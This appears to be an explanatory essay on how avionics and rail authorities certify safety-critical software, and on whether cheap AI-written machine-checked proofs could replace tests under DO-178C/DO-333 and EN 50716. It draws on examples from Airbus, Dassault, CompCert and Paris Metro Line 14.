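# Should cheap AI-written proofs change how safety-critical software is certified?

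## How safety-critical software is approved and what a proof shows

Software is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people. Such software moves the control surfaces of airliners, stops trains that run too fast and controls how hard a car brakes. Before it enters service, its developers must convince someone who did not write it that it is fit for use, mostly with evidence from reviews and tests. A mathematical proof that the code meets its requirements is another kind of evidence, which aviation authorities have accepted in some cases for more than a decade. AI systems can now write such proofs cheaply, which raises the question of whether the approval rules should change.

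### Law, standard and acceptance

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the EU. Under the US rule for large airplanes, which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single failure. A standard, rather than the law, sets out how to develop software that meets these requirements.

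The avionics software standard is DO-178C, published by the US standards body RTCA. RTCA's page *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* dates the first version to 1981 and the current one to 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the regulations. Developers may propose another method, but if they choose DO-178C they must follow it in all applicable respects. Under EASA's matching document, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it product by product.

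The last step is acceptance, which is decided one product at a time. An assessor, the person or body that judges whether the evidence for a piece of software satisfies the standard, reviews what the developer has submitted for each objective. If the assessor agrees that a piece of evidence satisfies the objective, the developer earns certification credit for it. A developer can therefore still seek credit for a proof that no standard foresaw, but must do more to justify it.

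Train control in the EU is approved in a similar way, but more bodies are involved. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026) lists standards that manufacturers may apply to meet the legal duty to manage risk, including EN 50716 for software. Its predecessor, EN 50128, can still be used during a transition period. Manufacturers who apply different standards must prove that these are at least equivalent. An accredited assessment body independently judges the risk management, a "notified body" certifies that the product conforms to the technical specification, and the EU Agency for Railways or a national authority authorises the vehicle. The railway association CER says in *Simplification of the European Vehicle Authorisation Process* (2026) that authorising an upgrade to a trainset with European train control takes one to four years, including the time spent preparing documents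 for the various bodies.

Cars are regulated more loosely. In Europe a national authority approves each vehicle type before sale, largely against UN regulations. In the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can order a recall. The main standard for safety-related car software, ISO 26262, is not law in either place. The assessor may be an outside firm or a separate department of the manufacturer.

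### Integrity levels

To determine how much scrutiny software needs, each standard assigns it an integrity level based on how much harm its failure could do. In avionics, this level follows from the severity classes that the FAA uses for whole systems. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes how the classes map to levels A to E.

| Failure condition | Typical worst effect on people aboard | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level |
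|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Such figures suit parts that wear out, because engineers can measure how often, for example, a valve sticks. Software fails differently, because a flawed line gives the same wrong output every time the triggering input arrives, and nobody knows beforehand how often that will be. The European Commission sets the same rate for the hazard of a train exceeding its speed or distance limits, but only for random failures.

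Testing every case would avoid this difficulty, but the FAA concedes that for complex systems this may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests. The substitute is "development assurance", a disciplined process for writing requirements, building to them and checking the result, which is more rigorous where the possible harm is greater. Level A therefore means that software has passed through the most demanding process, not that anyone has measured its failure rate as 10⁻⁹.

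Wind River's *What Is DO-178C?*, a software vendor's guide, gives 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B and 62 at level C. The number that call for a verifier other than the author falls much more sharply, from 30 at level A to 18 at level B and 5 at level C. Much of the extra confidence at level A comes from this independent checking, which matters when a machine writes both the code and the proof.

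Rail standards use safety integrity levels (SIL), with SIL 4 the highest. Automotive levels (ASIL) run from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. Aircraft software is graded in the opposite direction, with A the most critical.

### From requirement to machine code

Developers reach a running program in steps. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, set out the avionics version of the chain while they were helping to draft what became DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on proof and related methods. A small train function can illustrate it:

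- **System requirement.** The train must not run faster than the permitted speed.
- **High-level requirement.** The on-board software commands the brake whenever the measured speed exceeds the limit.
- **Low-level requirement.** A function receives `speed` and `limit` as whole numbers, in tenths of a km/h, and sets `brake` to true if `speed` is greater than `limit`.
- **Source code.** `brake = (speed > limit);`
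- **Executable object code.** The machine instructions that a compiler makes from the source code, and that the train's computer runs.

Real European on-board equipment calculates a changing speed profile from the train's characteristics and trackside information, supervises the train against that profile and intervenes when necessary. The toy version includes only the decision whether to intervene.

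A mistake can enter at each step, so verification compares each product with the one above it. In a review, people read the two side by side and make what Brown and colleagues call a qualitative assessment. An analysis is a repeatable examination, such as a calculation of how much memory the program can use. In a test, engineers run the executable on chosen inputs and compare the output with the requirements. They include abnormal inputs as well as normal ones to see whether the software is robust. They then check that every requirement has a test and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. A line that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

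### Two tests and a proof

A proof needs a target more exact than an English sentence. A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the software must do. For a single function it usually has two parts, in a scheme that Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, trace to work by the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare in 1969. The precondition constrains the inputs, and the postcondition constrains the outputs. For the brake function, with speeds up to 600 km/h:

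```
Precondition:   0 ≤ speed ≤ 6000  and  0 ≤ limit ≤ 6000
Postcondition:  if speed > limit, then brake = true
```

Suppose the programmer, with the whole-number display in the cab in mind, wrote this line instead of the correct one:

```
brake = (speed / 10 > limit / 10);
```

A tester tries a train at 170 km/h where the limit is 160. The function commands the brake, as it should. The tester then tries 150 km/h under the same limit, and the function leaves the brake alone. Both tests pass. (The second expectation is common sense rather than specification: the postcondition puts no condition on `brake` below the limit, so a function that braked all the time would satisfy it too.)

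If the train runs at 160.5 km/h, the brake stays off. In the C programming language, dividing whole numbers discards the remainder, so 1605 / 10 and 1600 / 10 both give 160, and 160 is not greater than 160.

An experienced tester would try values just above the limit and catch this fault. A computer could even test every possible pair of inputs in seconds, since there are only 6,001 × 6,001, or about 36 million. Testing every case quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A function with six inputs, each with 6,001 possible values, has about 4.7 × 10²² cases, and testing them all at a billion per second would take roughly one and a half million years.

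A proof goes about it differently. It treats the line of code as a formula. Take the postcondition and put in place of `brake` the expression that the code assigns to it. For the faulty line, the statement to prove becomes:

```
if speed > limit, then speed / 10 > limit / 10
```

This has to hold for every pair of inputs that the precondition allows. It fails for 1605 and 1600, so no proof exists, and a good tool will show the engineer that pair. For the correct line, the same substitution gives "if speed > limit, then speed > limit", which holds for all 36 million pairs. We know this without trying any of them, and it would hold for any number of pairs. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, while a test covers only the cases tried. Brown and colleagues point out that a finite set of tests therefore cannot in general verify a requirement that something must always or never happen,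 but formal analysis sometimes can.

Such methods are called formal analysis and fall into three families. Theorem proving builds a logical argument from the code to the property, as in the example. Model checking explores every behaviour of a mathematical model of the program and, if one breaks the property, returns it as a counterexample. Abstract interpretation runs the program on cautious approximations of its values, such as the range "0 to 6000" instead of a particular speed, and so covers all executions at once.

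### What the proof leaves to trust

A tool from any of these families provides little assurance unless its analysis is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. Many popular bug-finding tools are unsound by design, because their makers would rather miss some faults than overwhelm users with warnings. A sound tool can still raise false alarms. The draft guidance that Brown and colleagues describe allows only sound methods and calls for developers to justify the soundness of each one.

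In theorem proving, finding a proof can be very hard, but checking a finished one is mechanical. A proof checker is the program that accepts or rejects a proof, as distinct from whatever wrote it, and a machine-checked proof is one whose every step such a program has checked. The writer can be an expert, a search program or an AI system prone to inventing things. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that invented nonsense does no harm, because the checker will reject it and the AI must try again. The argument is good, but it applies only to formal tools that produce a proof a separate checker can examine. Some tools return only a verdict, so the assessor has to decide how far to rely on the tool itself, which is the subject of tool qualification.

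The brake proof covers only two numbers in a computer's memory. If the wheels slide and the sensor delivers 1500 while the train is doing 170 km/h, the function will leave the brake off, exactly as specified. If a fault delivers 7000, the precondition is false and the proof gives no guarantee. A compiler error could turn a correct line into wrong instructions. The postcondition also sets no deadline for the brake command. The trusted base is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for it to hold of the real system. For the brake function, it includes the specification, the assumptions about the sensor, the proof checker, the compiler and the processor.

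Tests also have a trusted base, but a different one. Unlike a proof about source code, a test on the real computer exercises the compiler and the processor along with the code, and a test on a real train exercises the sensor.

### Cost, and what else has to hold

Proof is still rare in certified software, and Kleppmann attributes this to difficulty and expense. His example is seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. As of 2009, its proof had taken 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code, and ran to 200,000 lines. For most systems, he argues, bugs have cost less than proofs, but AI would remove that obstacle if it removed the labour.

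Experience in aviation complicates Kleppmann's explanation. Moy and Ledinot, writing with colleagues from Airbus and elsewhere, report that Airbus replaced some unit tests (tests of single functions) with proofs on parts of the A380, A350 and A400M software, and that the proofs took less effort overall, mainly because they made maintenance easier. The standard did not yet provide for this, so Airbus agreed an alternative method with the authorities. The article doesn't quantify the saving, and its authors had an interest in the method's success. Still, for small functions and largely automatic tools, the effort was apparently not prohibitive even in 2013. The seL4 figures describe a much more ambitious kind of proof, for which Kleppmann's explanation looks stronger.

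As of 2013, Moy and Ledinot knew of no deaths since 1992, when the previous version of the avionics standard appeared, that had been attributed to software failing to implement its requirements. They also observe that errors found in service tend to be in the requirements themselves. A proof that code meets its requirements would not find those errors. In aviation, at least, cheap proofs may therefore do more to reduce costs than to prevent deaths. Moy and Ledinot report that verification can cost up to seven times as much as the other development activities.

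Whether cheap proofs should change certification therefore depends partly on whether cost was what kept proofs out. Even if proofs become free, an assessor needs grounds to believe four things before a proof may replace a review or a test: that the specification captures what the engineers meant, that its assumptions hold on the actual train or aircraft, that the tools are reliable enough for this use, and that what holds for the source code also holds for the machine code.

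## Which tests a proof may replace in avionics

Before 2011, developers who wanted to use a proof in place of tests on aircraft software had to make the case for it from scratch. DO-178B, the 1992 version of the avionics standard, mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative, and many of its objectives referred explicitly to tests. Airbus earned certification credit for proofs on the A380, but Joyce reports in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) that the authorities were apparently hard to persuade. Other users complained that the standard gave no objective criteria for judging a proof. In 2005 RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, assigned a subgroup to address such complaints.

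The subgroup included people from Airbus, NASA, tool vendors, the FAA and EASA. Its work became DO-333, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, published in December 2011 together with DO-178C. The supplement follows the core standard almost paragraph by paragraph and sets out what changes when a developer offers formal analysis instead of some of the testing. A team that runs a proof tool to catch bugs early but still does all the usual tests does not need it.

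The FAA's AC 20-115D and EASA's AMC 20-115D recognise both DO-178C and DO-333. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a study in NASA's archive, notes that applicants can therefore seek credit for a proof without first justifying it as an alternative method. They still have to convince the assessor that their project meets DO-333's conditions.

### The tests that may go and the tests that stay

DO-178C sets five objectives for the executable code, and developers normally meet all five by testing.

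| Objective for the executable code | Usual evidence | May a proof serve instead? | Airbus practice as of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the high-level requirements | Integration tests | Yes | Tests |
| Copes with abnormal inputs, judged against the high-level requirements | Integration tests | Yes | Tests |
| Meets the low-level requirements | Unit tests | Yes | Proof, for parts of the software |
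| Copes with abnormal inputs, judged against the low-level requirements | Unit tests | Yes | Proof, for parts of the software, except for run-time errors |
| Works with the target computer | Tests on that computer | No | Tests |

A proof may replace some tests but not all of them. Two accounts by people close to the process differ because they refer to different rows of the table. In 2010, while the subgroup was still drafting, Brown and colleagues wrote that testing "will always remain mandatory". Three years later Moy and Ledinot described tests that Airbus had stopped running. Pothon and Ochem write in *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software* (2025) that formal analysis may satisfy every objective for the executable code except compatibility with the target computer. AdaCore sells proof tools and has a reason to read the rules generously. But Pothon co-chaired another of the DO-178C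 subgroups, and Joyce, describing the approved draft, also says that some testing is always necessary, however much a developer proves.

The published text of DO-333 goes further than Brown and colleagues expected. They thought testing would be "the primary means" of verifying the executable code, but the passage that Moy and Ledinot quote from DO-333 allows that formal methods "might be the primary source of evidence" for many objectives.

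The rules allow proofs to replace more kinds of tests than Airbus uses them for. In practice, proofs have replaced only unit tests. Airbus still runs integration tests because it writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language, which is not exact enough for a prover. Integration tests also check timing and the interaction with hardware.

The objectives stay the same whichever kind of evidence a developer offers. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that using a proof affects a different group of objectives, those for checking that the verification was adequate.

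### Conditions for credit

DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. The model may be a set of requirements, a design, source code or even object code, but its notation must have a mathematically defined syntax and meaning. Ordinary programming languages often don't meet this requirement. Ada, for instance, does not specify the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression. If a line adds the results of two functions, and each function changes a variable that the other reads, the sum may depend on the compiler. A proof that assumes one order does not cover the other. SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for proof, avoids the problem by banning functions with such side effects.

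The analysis must be sound, and the developer has to justify this for each method. Joyce points out that the justification has to cover the logic, the tools that implement it, any added axioms, and the assumptions about the subject matter. He did not know what an authority would accept as objective evidence of soundness. Pothon and Ochem advise the developer to get details of the underlying theory from the tool's supplier, write the justification into the plan that tells the authority how the project will comply, and submit it early. Developers must also assess the tools under the tool qualification rules in DO-330.

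Every assumption also needs a justification. The brake proof in the previous section assumed that `speed` and `limit` lie between 0 and 6000. A broken sensor could produce a value outside that range, and the requirements should specify what the software does then. A mistake elsewhere in the program could also produce one. A prover can catch such a mistake because it checks the precondition at each call and reports any call where it cannot prove that the precondition holds.

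If engineers translate an English requirement into formal notation, someone must also show by review or analysis that the formal statement is a "conservative representation" of the original, meaning that whatever is true of the representation is also true of the original. Suppose the original requirement is to brake at every speed above a limit. A formal version that requires braking at every speed above a threshold 1 km/h below the limit is stricter but conservative, because code that meets it also brakes at every speed above the limit. A threshold 1 km/h above the limit would not be conservative, because the code could then fail to brake at speeds just over the limit.

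Simplifying a model can break this rule in less obvious ways. Joyce describes a system that switches electrical power on and off in response to three inputs, x, y and z, and supposes that a modeller leaves out y for simplicity. In one such model, the power stays off from each z until the next x, but in the real system y can also turn it on. A proof that relied on the power being off could be valid at every step and still be wrong about the equipment. Joyce said in 2011 that it was not entirely clear how a developer should show that a model is conservative. Brown and colleagues add that showing this gets harder as the gap between the informal and formal statements widens.

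Finally, aircraft run object code, but most proofs are about source code. The developer must therefore either show that what was proved of the source code also holds for the compiled code, which is called property preservation, or prove the object code directly. *Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage Objectives* describes a proof of concept for the direct approach, built by two small British companies, D-RisQ and Lemma1.

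Cheap AI-written proofs would leave most of this work unchanged, because reviewing the translation and the assumptions takes just as long whatever the proof costs.

### What stands in for structural coverage

Testers use structural coverage to judge whether they have tested enough. A proof does not run the code, so there is no coverage to measure, but requirements can still be missing and the program can still contain unintended code. DO-333 therefore defines four activities that developers carry out in place of coverage measurement.

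**Complete coverage of each requirement.** The developer shows that every requirement has a proof and that every assumption behind each proof has been verified. The proof for the brake function covers all 36 million permitted pairs of inputs, so the developer only has to justify the permitted range.

**Completeness of the set of requirements.** For all input conditions, the requirements must specify the output, and for every output they must specify the input conditions. The brake function fails this check, because its postcondition says nothing about speeds at or below the limit. A second case repairs it:

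```
if speed > limit, then brake = true
if speed ≤ limit, then brake = false
```

A tool can confirm that the two cases never overlap, that together they cover every permitted input, and that each mentions the output. Reviewers check the rest by hand. Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement. For example, if the brake should stay on until the train has stopped but nobody wrote that down, the two cases above still look complete.

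**Unintended dataflow.** If the function also reset the train's distance counter, both cases would still hold, since neither mentions it. Developers guard against this by declaring which variables a function may read and write, and which inputs each output depends on. Tools such as SPARK's then check the code against these declarations.

**Extraneous code** is code that traces to no requirement, including lines that can never run, such as a block that executes only if `speed` is both above and below `limit`. The postcondition holds with or without the block, so proving it does not reveal the block. DO-333 calls for a review or a non-formal analysis here. According to Moy and Ledinot, computability theory rules out a tool that finds every unreachable line without raising so many false alarms that nobody would use it. A practical tool would miss some lines, which would make it unsound, and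 DO-178C does not accept unsound tools.

Under the draft that Brown and colleagues describe, a developer who cannot show that the requirements are complete must go back to structural coverage analysis, which means writing and running tests. Joyce feared that this would happen often. He noted that formal methods were not commonly used to find unintended functions, and that without a practical way to do so, developers might do almost as much testing as before.

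For low-level requirements, Airbus has shown that his fear was too pessimistic. Its prover checks that each function's contract (its precondition and postcondition) specifies a behaviour for every input, and engineers check by hand that the contract gives a value for each output. They also compare the flow of data in the code with the design. An independent reviewer then looks for unreachable code. Two of these steps are manual, so even here the substitute for coverage relies only partly on proof.

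When the subgroup finished its work, it considered it practical to establish coverage for a software component by proof or by testing, but not by a combination of the two. A team that proved four-fifths of a component's requirements could not simply test the remaining fifth and count the whole component as covered. How much this restricts a project depends on how much software counts as one component. Airbus later chose between proof and testing separately for each function.

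### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus began moving formal tools from research into its avionics teams in 2001, according to *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues. Airbus's main technique, which it calls unit proof, replaces unit tests with a proof that a function meets its low-level requirements. In *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris stress that only the design phase and the unit verification changed when Airbus introduced unit proof for a critical A380 application.

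During detailed design, an engineer writes the function's low-level requirements as a contract and a list of permitted data flows. Once the function is written in C, a tool extracts its data and control flows, and an engineer compares them with the design. The tool then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract, and the engineer examines whatever it could not prove. The tool can repeat the process automatically when the function changes, which is why Moy and Ledinot attribute much of the saving to maintenance.

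*Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, explains that the gains were limited at first because Airbus still wrote most designs informally, its test frameworks did not fit with formal methods and the tools did not work together. Engineers therefore spent a lot of effort preparing inputs for the provers. In 2018 Airbus was introducing a process in which engineers write the design in formal languages, and software generates the contracts, test frameworks and much of the code skeleton from it. The same contract can serve for a proof or a test, so a team can switch between them without rewriting the design. If the team does not prove a function, it must test that function to the usual structural coverage criterion.

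Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. On two medium-sized projects, Brahmi and colleagues found that unit proof could verify about 90% of the implementation, and that about 90% of the proofs ran automatically once engineers had supplied the loop invariants. A loop invariant is a statement that stays true each time the program repeats a loop. Provers often need one because they cannot determine in advance how many times the loop will run. Brahmi and colleagues were "very confident" of a 50% productivity gain, but had not yet measured it.

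Two years later, *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) reported on three new avionics products and about 60 developers. The teams proved 98.5% of the software's 3,315 C functions. They unit-tested the other 50 or so, along with 230 assembly-language routines, which the prover does not handle. In total, about 92% of the C functions and assembly routines had a proof instead of unit tests. The certification authority had accepted the plans, the projects kept to their schedules, and Airbus made the process mandatory for all new avionics software it develops in-house.

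Only 336 functions, or 10%, needed hand-written loop invariants, and only 75 needed a person to help finish a proof. An AI system that did all of this work would save some labour, but conventional tools already find most of the proofs on this kind of code. The difficulties the Airbus team lists are mostly about design. Some modules took more effort than expected because developers struggled to turn informal requirements into formal ones. Developers also sometimes wrote the code before the contract. This undermines the method, because a contract copied from the code will contain the same mistakes, and the proof will still succeed.

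### Dassault's robustness proofs and NASA's case studies

Dassault Aviation used proof for a different purpose, on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. A tool generates the C code from a graphical model, in units of roughly 50,000 lines. The model relies on a few hundred assertions, most of which simply limit the values that may enter a library function. Dassault wanted to show that no input, normal or abnormal, could violate them.

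Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assertions, and theorem provers dealt with the rest. The setup took a specialist about a person-month and required a few extra assertions about numerically intensive functions. The manual analysis it replaced also took about a person-month, but engineers had to repeat it for every release. Dassault therefore saved nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one.

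Dassault's proofs replaced a manual argument. Moy and Ledinot describe this as proof replacing robustness testing, but by their own account Dassault had considered such tests costly and inconclusive, and had never run them. Replacing a manual argument arguably improves safety more than replacing a good test, but it isn't evidence that a proof can replace a test. The work was also experimental, whereas Airbus used unit proof on certified aircraft.

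NASA expected that developers and authorities would need more guidance than DO-333 contains, and in 2012 it commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins. The resulting report, *Formal methods case studies for DO-333* (Cofer and Miller, 2014), applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same two-channel flight guidance system, and sets out the evidence each method produces for DO-178C's verification objectives. According to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, the material does not represent a complete certification effort. It shows an assessor what such evidence might look like, but no authority had to decide whether to accept it.

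### Verification costs and the accident record

Moy and Ledinot put the cost of verification in avionics at up to seven times that of other development activities, which would make it almost 88% of the total. Brahmi and colleagues put the share at Airbus in 2018 at about 70% and said it was growing. These figures don't contradict each other, because the first is a maximum and the second describes a single company. On either figure there is a lot of money to save, but unit proof affects only part of it, because integration tests, requirements reviews and tests on the target computer all remain.

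There is less room to reduce deaths. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that no fatalities since 1992 had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements, and that claim needs checking against later accidents. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 do not contradict it, because the flight control software did what its requirements specified. The Airbus A400M crash near Seville in May 2015 is a harder case. It killed four of the six people on board, after calibration data for three of the engines had been erased during a software installation. Strictly, that was an error in loading data rather than in implementing a requirement, and a proof about the engine control code would probably have assumed the data was intact.

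Both cases are consistent with the claim, but they are not a review of thirteen years of accidents. The claim is also limited evidence, because redundant computers and trained pilots can keep a software fault from killing anyone. Good results with past software don't guarantee the same for future software, and Moy and Ledinot report that many people in the industry doubt that testing will be sufficient as avionics becomes more complex. Still, developers achieved this record almost entirely with reviews and tests, so anyone who proposes to replace a test with a proof should have to show that the proof finds at least the same faults.

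### How widely developers use DO-333

For years, hardly anyone seemed to use the supplement. In February 2017, more than five years after its publication, Moy (2017) wrote in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* that no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using it. He considered the lack of a general consensus on how to apply it a major obstacle. Moy manages the SPARK product at AdaCore and was promoting his own process as the remedy, but a tool vendor also has little reason to understate demand.

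Airbus has since supplied the clearest public example, but there is little other evidence. Pothon and Ochem still describe experience with replacing tests as "somewhat limited", although the remark may date from 2017, when their booklet first appeared. They also warn that acceptance depends on the project, and that one auditor may want more justification than another for the same method. Tools are another obstacle. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* reports that formal methods tools had rarely been qualified before the agency studied the question in 2014–2016.

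These obstacles are separate from the labour of writing proofs, and a recent success shows how much they can matter. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program prescribes. In early 2026 it was qualified for a new computer on the ATR 42 and 72 regional aircraft. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) calls this the first time that developers of critical avionics software could claim credit under DO-178C and DO-333 for using a compiler. With that credit, proofs about source code can replace some of the tests on object code. AbsInt sells the compiler, but the research project behind it also describes the qualification as "a huge effort". It came almost eighteen years after CompCert's first public release in March 2008.

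## How rail standards credit proof

Railways put proved software into service well before aviation had rules for it. Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains, and its engineers had proved the safety software against a mathematical model instead of testing each module. European rail standards also recommend proof by name. They list techniques and grade each one, whereas DO-178C lists objectives and leaves developers to choose the evidence.

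### Grades and approved combinations

EN 50716, published as *Railway Applications* (2023) by CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, replaces EN 50128 and the standard for software on board trains, EN 50657. For each safety integrity level (SIL), its tables grade a technique as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, or make no recommendation. SIL 1 and SIL 2 always have the same grades, as do SIL 3 and SIL 4.

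A supplier who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique must record the reasons for using something else. A supplier may use a "not recommended" technique, but must also give reasons. Only techniques graded "mandatory" have no permitted alternative.

Some tables also list approved combinations of techniques. A supplier that uses an approved combination does not have to explain why it left out the other highly recommended techniques. The assessor "shall accept" the combination "as valid" and checks only that the supplier applied the techniques correctly. If the supplier justifies a different set, the assessor may accept it but doesn't have to.

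| Technique in EN 50716 | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal methods, as a form of modelling | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof of a software component | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static analysis of a component | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Dynamic testing of a component | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Dynamic testing of the whole software | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
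| Formal proof of configuration data | No recommendation | Highly recommended |
| Functional testing of configuration data | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| AI and machine learning in the software architecture | Not recommended | Not recommended |

These grades give proof less credit than they appear to. Formal methods are one of ten highly recommended modelling techniques, and the supplier has to choose only one, so it could use a data flow diagram instead. For components at SIL 3 and SIL 4, the approved combinations are dynamic testing and structural coverage with either formal proof or static analysis. A proof can therefore replace static analysis, which includes design reviews and data flow checks, but it can't replace the tests. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, no approved combination for components includes proof.

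On paper, avionics gives proof more credit than rail does, because DO-333 allows it to replace unit tests even at level A. A SIL 4 supplier who wanted to drop unit tests would have no approved combination to rely on, but would have some room to negotiate. A note allows suppliers to measure the coverage of components during later integration tests or tests of the whole software, and according to an annex of guidance, formal proofs can reduce the need for certain activities. The assessor would have to judge which activities, and by how much.

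CENELEC is also cautious about what proof can achieve. The introduction to EN 50716 warns that nobody knows how to prove fairly complex safety-related software free of faults, and that specification and design mistakes are the hardest to rule out.

### Changes since EN 50128

EN 50128 listed formal methods separately in its tables for requirements and for design, where they were recommended at SIL 1 and SIL 2 and highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4. EN 50716 includes them under modelling instead, but keeps the same recommendation levels for formal proof of components.

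A change to the rules on programming languages may matter more to anyone writing proofs. EN 50128 graded languages by name, and Ada was highly recommended from SIL 1 upwards, according to AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128*. EN 50716 grades the properties of a language instead. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the language must have a documented and defined operational semantics, which describes what each construct does when the program runs. A prover needs that description too, as the earlier example of Ada's evaluation order showed.

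National standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. Software developed under any version of EN 50128 may still count as compliant, so proofs and tests from older projects keep their value.

### The rating for artificial intelligence

EN 50128 and EN 50716 both advise against AI at every SIL, but the rating was written for AI that responds to faults in the running system, not for AI that writes proofs. VDE Verlag's preview of the German edition of EN 50128 lists the technique as "AI Fault Correction". EN 50716 widens the entry to AI and machine learning in general but keeps it in the software architecture table, next to other run-time measures such as error-detecting codes.

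CENELEC's reasons also concern AI that performs some of the train's functions. The training data may omit situations that arise in service. Engineers cannot analyse the structure of the trained software, so they don't know how much of it their tests have covered. It is hard to confirm that the software has learned the right function, and a small change to an image can completely change how the software classifies it. If an AI system writes a proof and a proof checker accepts it, the AI system does not run on the train.

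The 2023 text doesn't make this distinction explicit, and some readers evidently missed it. BSI's *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications* proposes an amendment to address "misunderstandings" about AI without changing the technical requirements. The resulting draft, previewed in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, appeared in April 2026. It explains that the architecture table is "not directly applicable" to support tools or to the production of source code, and that AI may form part of tools in any of the three rail tool classes. Comments closed in June 2026, and publication is planned for April 2027.

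The draft also warns that cloud-based tools change over time, which makes their results hard to reproduce. It advises suppliers to record versions and consider keeping local copies. Reproducibility is less of a problem for machine-checked proofs, because an assessor can rerun the checker on a saved proof even if the AI model that wrote it no longer exists.

### How refinement works

Line 14's software was developed with the B method, which dates from the late 1980s. *B in Large-Scale Projects* (Essamé and Dollé, 2006) describes Line 14 as the method's first successful industrial use and credits Siemens Transportation Systems. Engineers using B develop and prove a program in stages, a process called refinement. They start with a model too abstract to run and replace it with more and more concrete versions until they reach code. At each step they prove that the new version does only what the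 previous one allows.

The brake function from the first section can illustrate it. Suppose a long train can stand on several track sections at once and must obey the lowest of their speed limits. The abstract model might be:

```
L          the set of limits on the sections under the train
enter(x):  L becomes L ∪ {x}
check:     brake becomes any value such that
           if speed > min(L), then brake = true
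```

This says what must happen when the train enters a section with limit x, and when the software checks the speed. It doesn't say how to find the lowest limit, and it leaves the brake open when the train is not speeding. The first refinement settles both:

```
m          a single number, with m = min(L)
enter(x):  if x < m, then m becomes x
check:     brake becomes (speed > m)
```

The condition `m = min(L)` links the two versions. A tool uses it to generate proof obligations, the statements that must be true for the step to be correct. One is that if `m = min(L)` before the train enters the section, then `m = min(L ∪ {x})` afterwards. If x is less than m, the new minimum is x, and the code sets m to x. Otherwise, the minimum and m both stay the same. Another obligation is that `check` chooses a value the abstract model allows, which it does because `m = min(L)`.

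Now suppose the engineer types `x > m` by mistake. When a train enters an 80 km/h section from a 160 km/h section, m stays at 1600 (in tenths of a km/h) while min(L) falls to 800. The obligation is false, so nobody can prove it. The prover may report only that it failed, so an engineer has to work out whether the model is wrong or the proof needs manual guidance.

So far the model does not cover trains leaving a section. When the train leaves the 80 km/h section, m alone is not enough to find the next-lowest limit. A further refinement would store all the limits in an array and search it with a loop, which adds obligations to prove that the loop ends and never reads outside the array.

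The last version uses only constructs that ordinary programming languages have, and another tool translates it into Ada. The chain of proofs connects the first model to the last, but it can't show that the first model is right. If the engineers had written max(L) where they meant min(L), the code could follow the model and every proof obligation would still hold. The translator and the Ada compiler also have to be trusted.

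### Line 14 and its record

*Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems*, a paper on the website of the B tool Atelier B, reports that line 14 needed over 110,000 lines of B models, which produced 86,000 lines of Ada. In *Scalability of Formal Methods*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Mentre (2014) gives figures for large B projects that imply about 27,000 proof obligations for line 14. The prover handled about 92% of these automatically, and skilled engineers guided it through proofs of all the remaining 2,200 or so.

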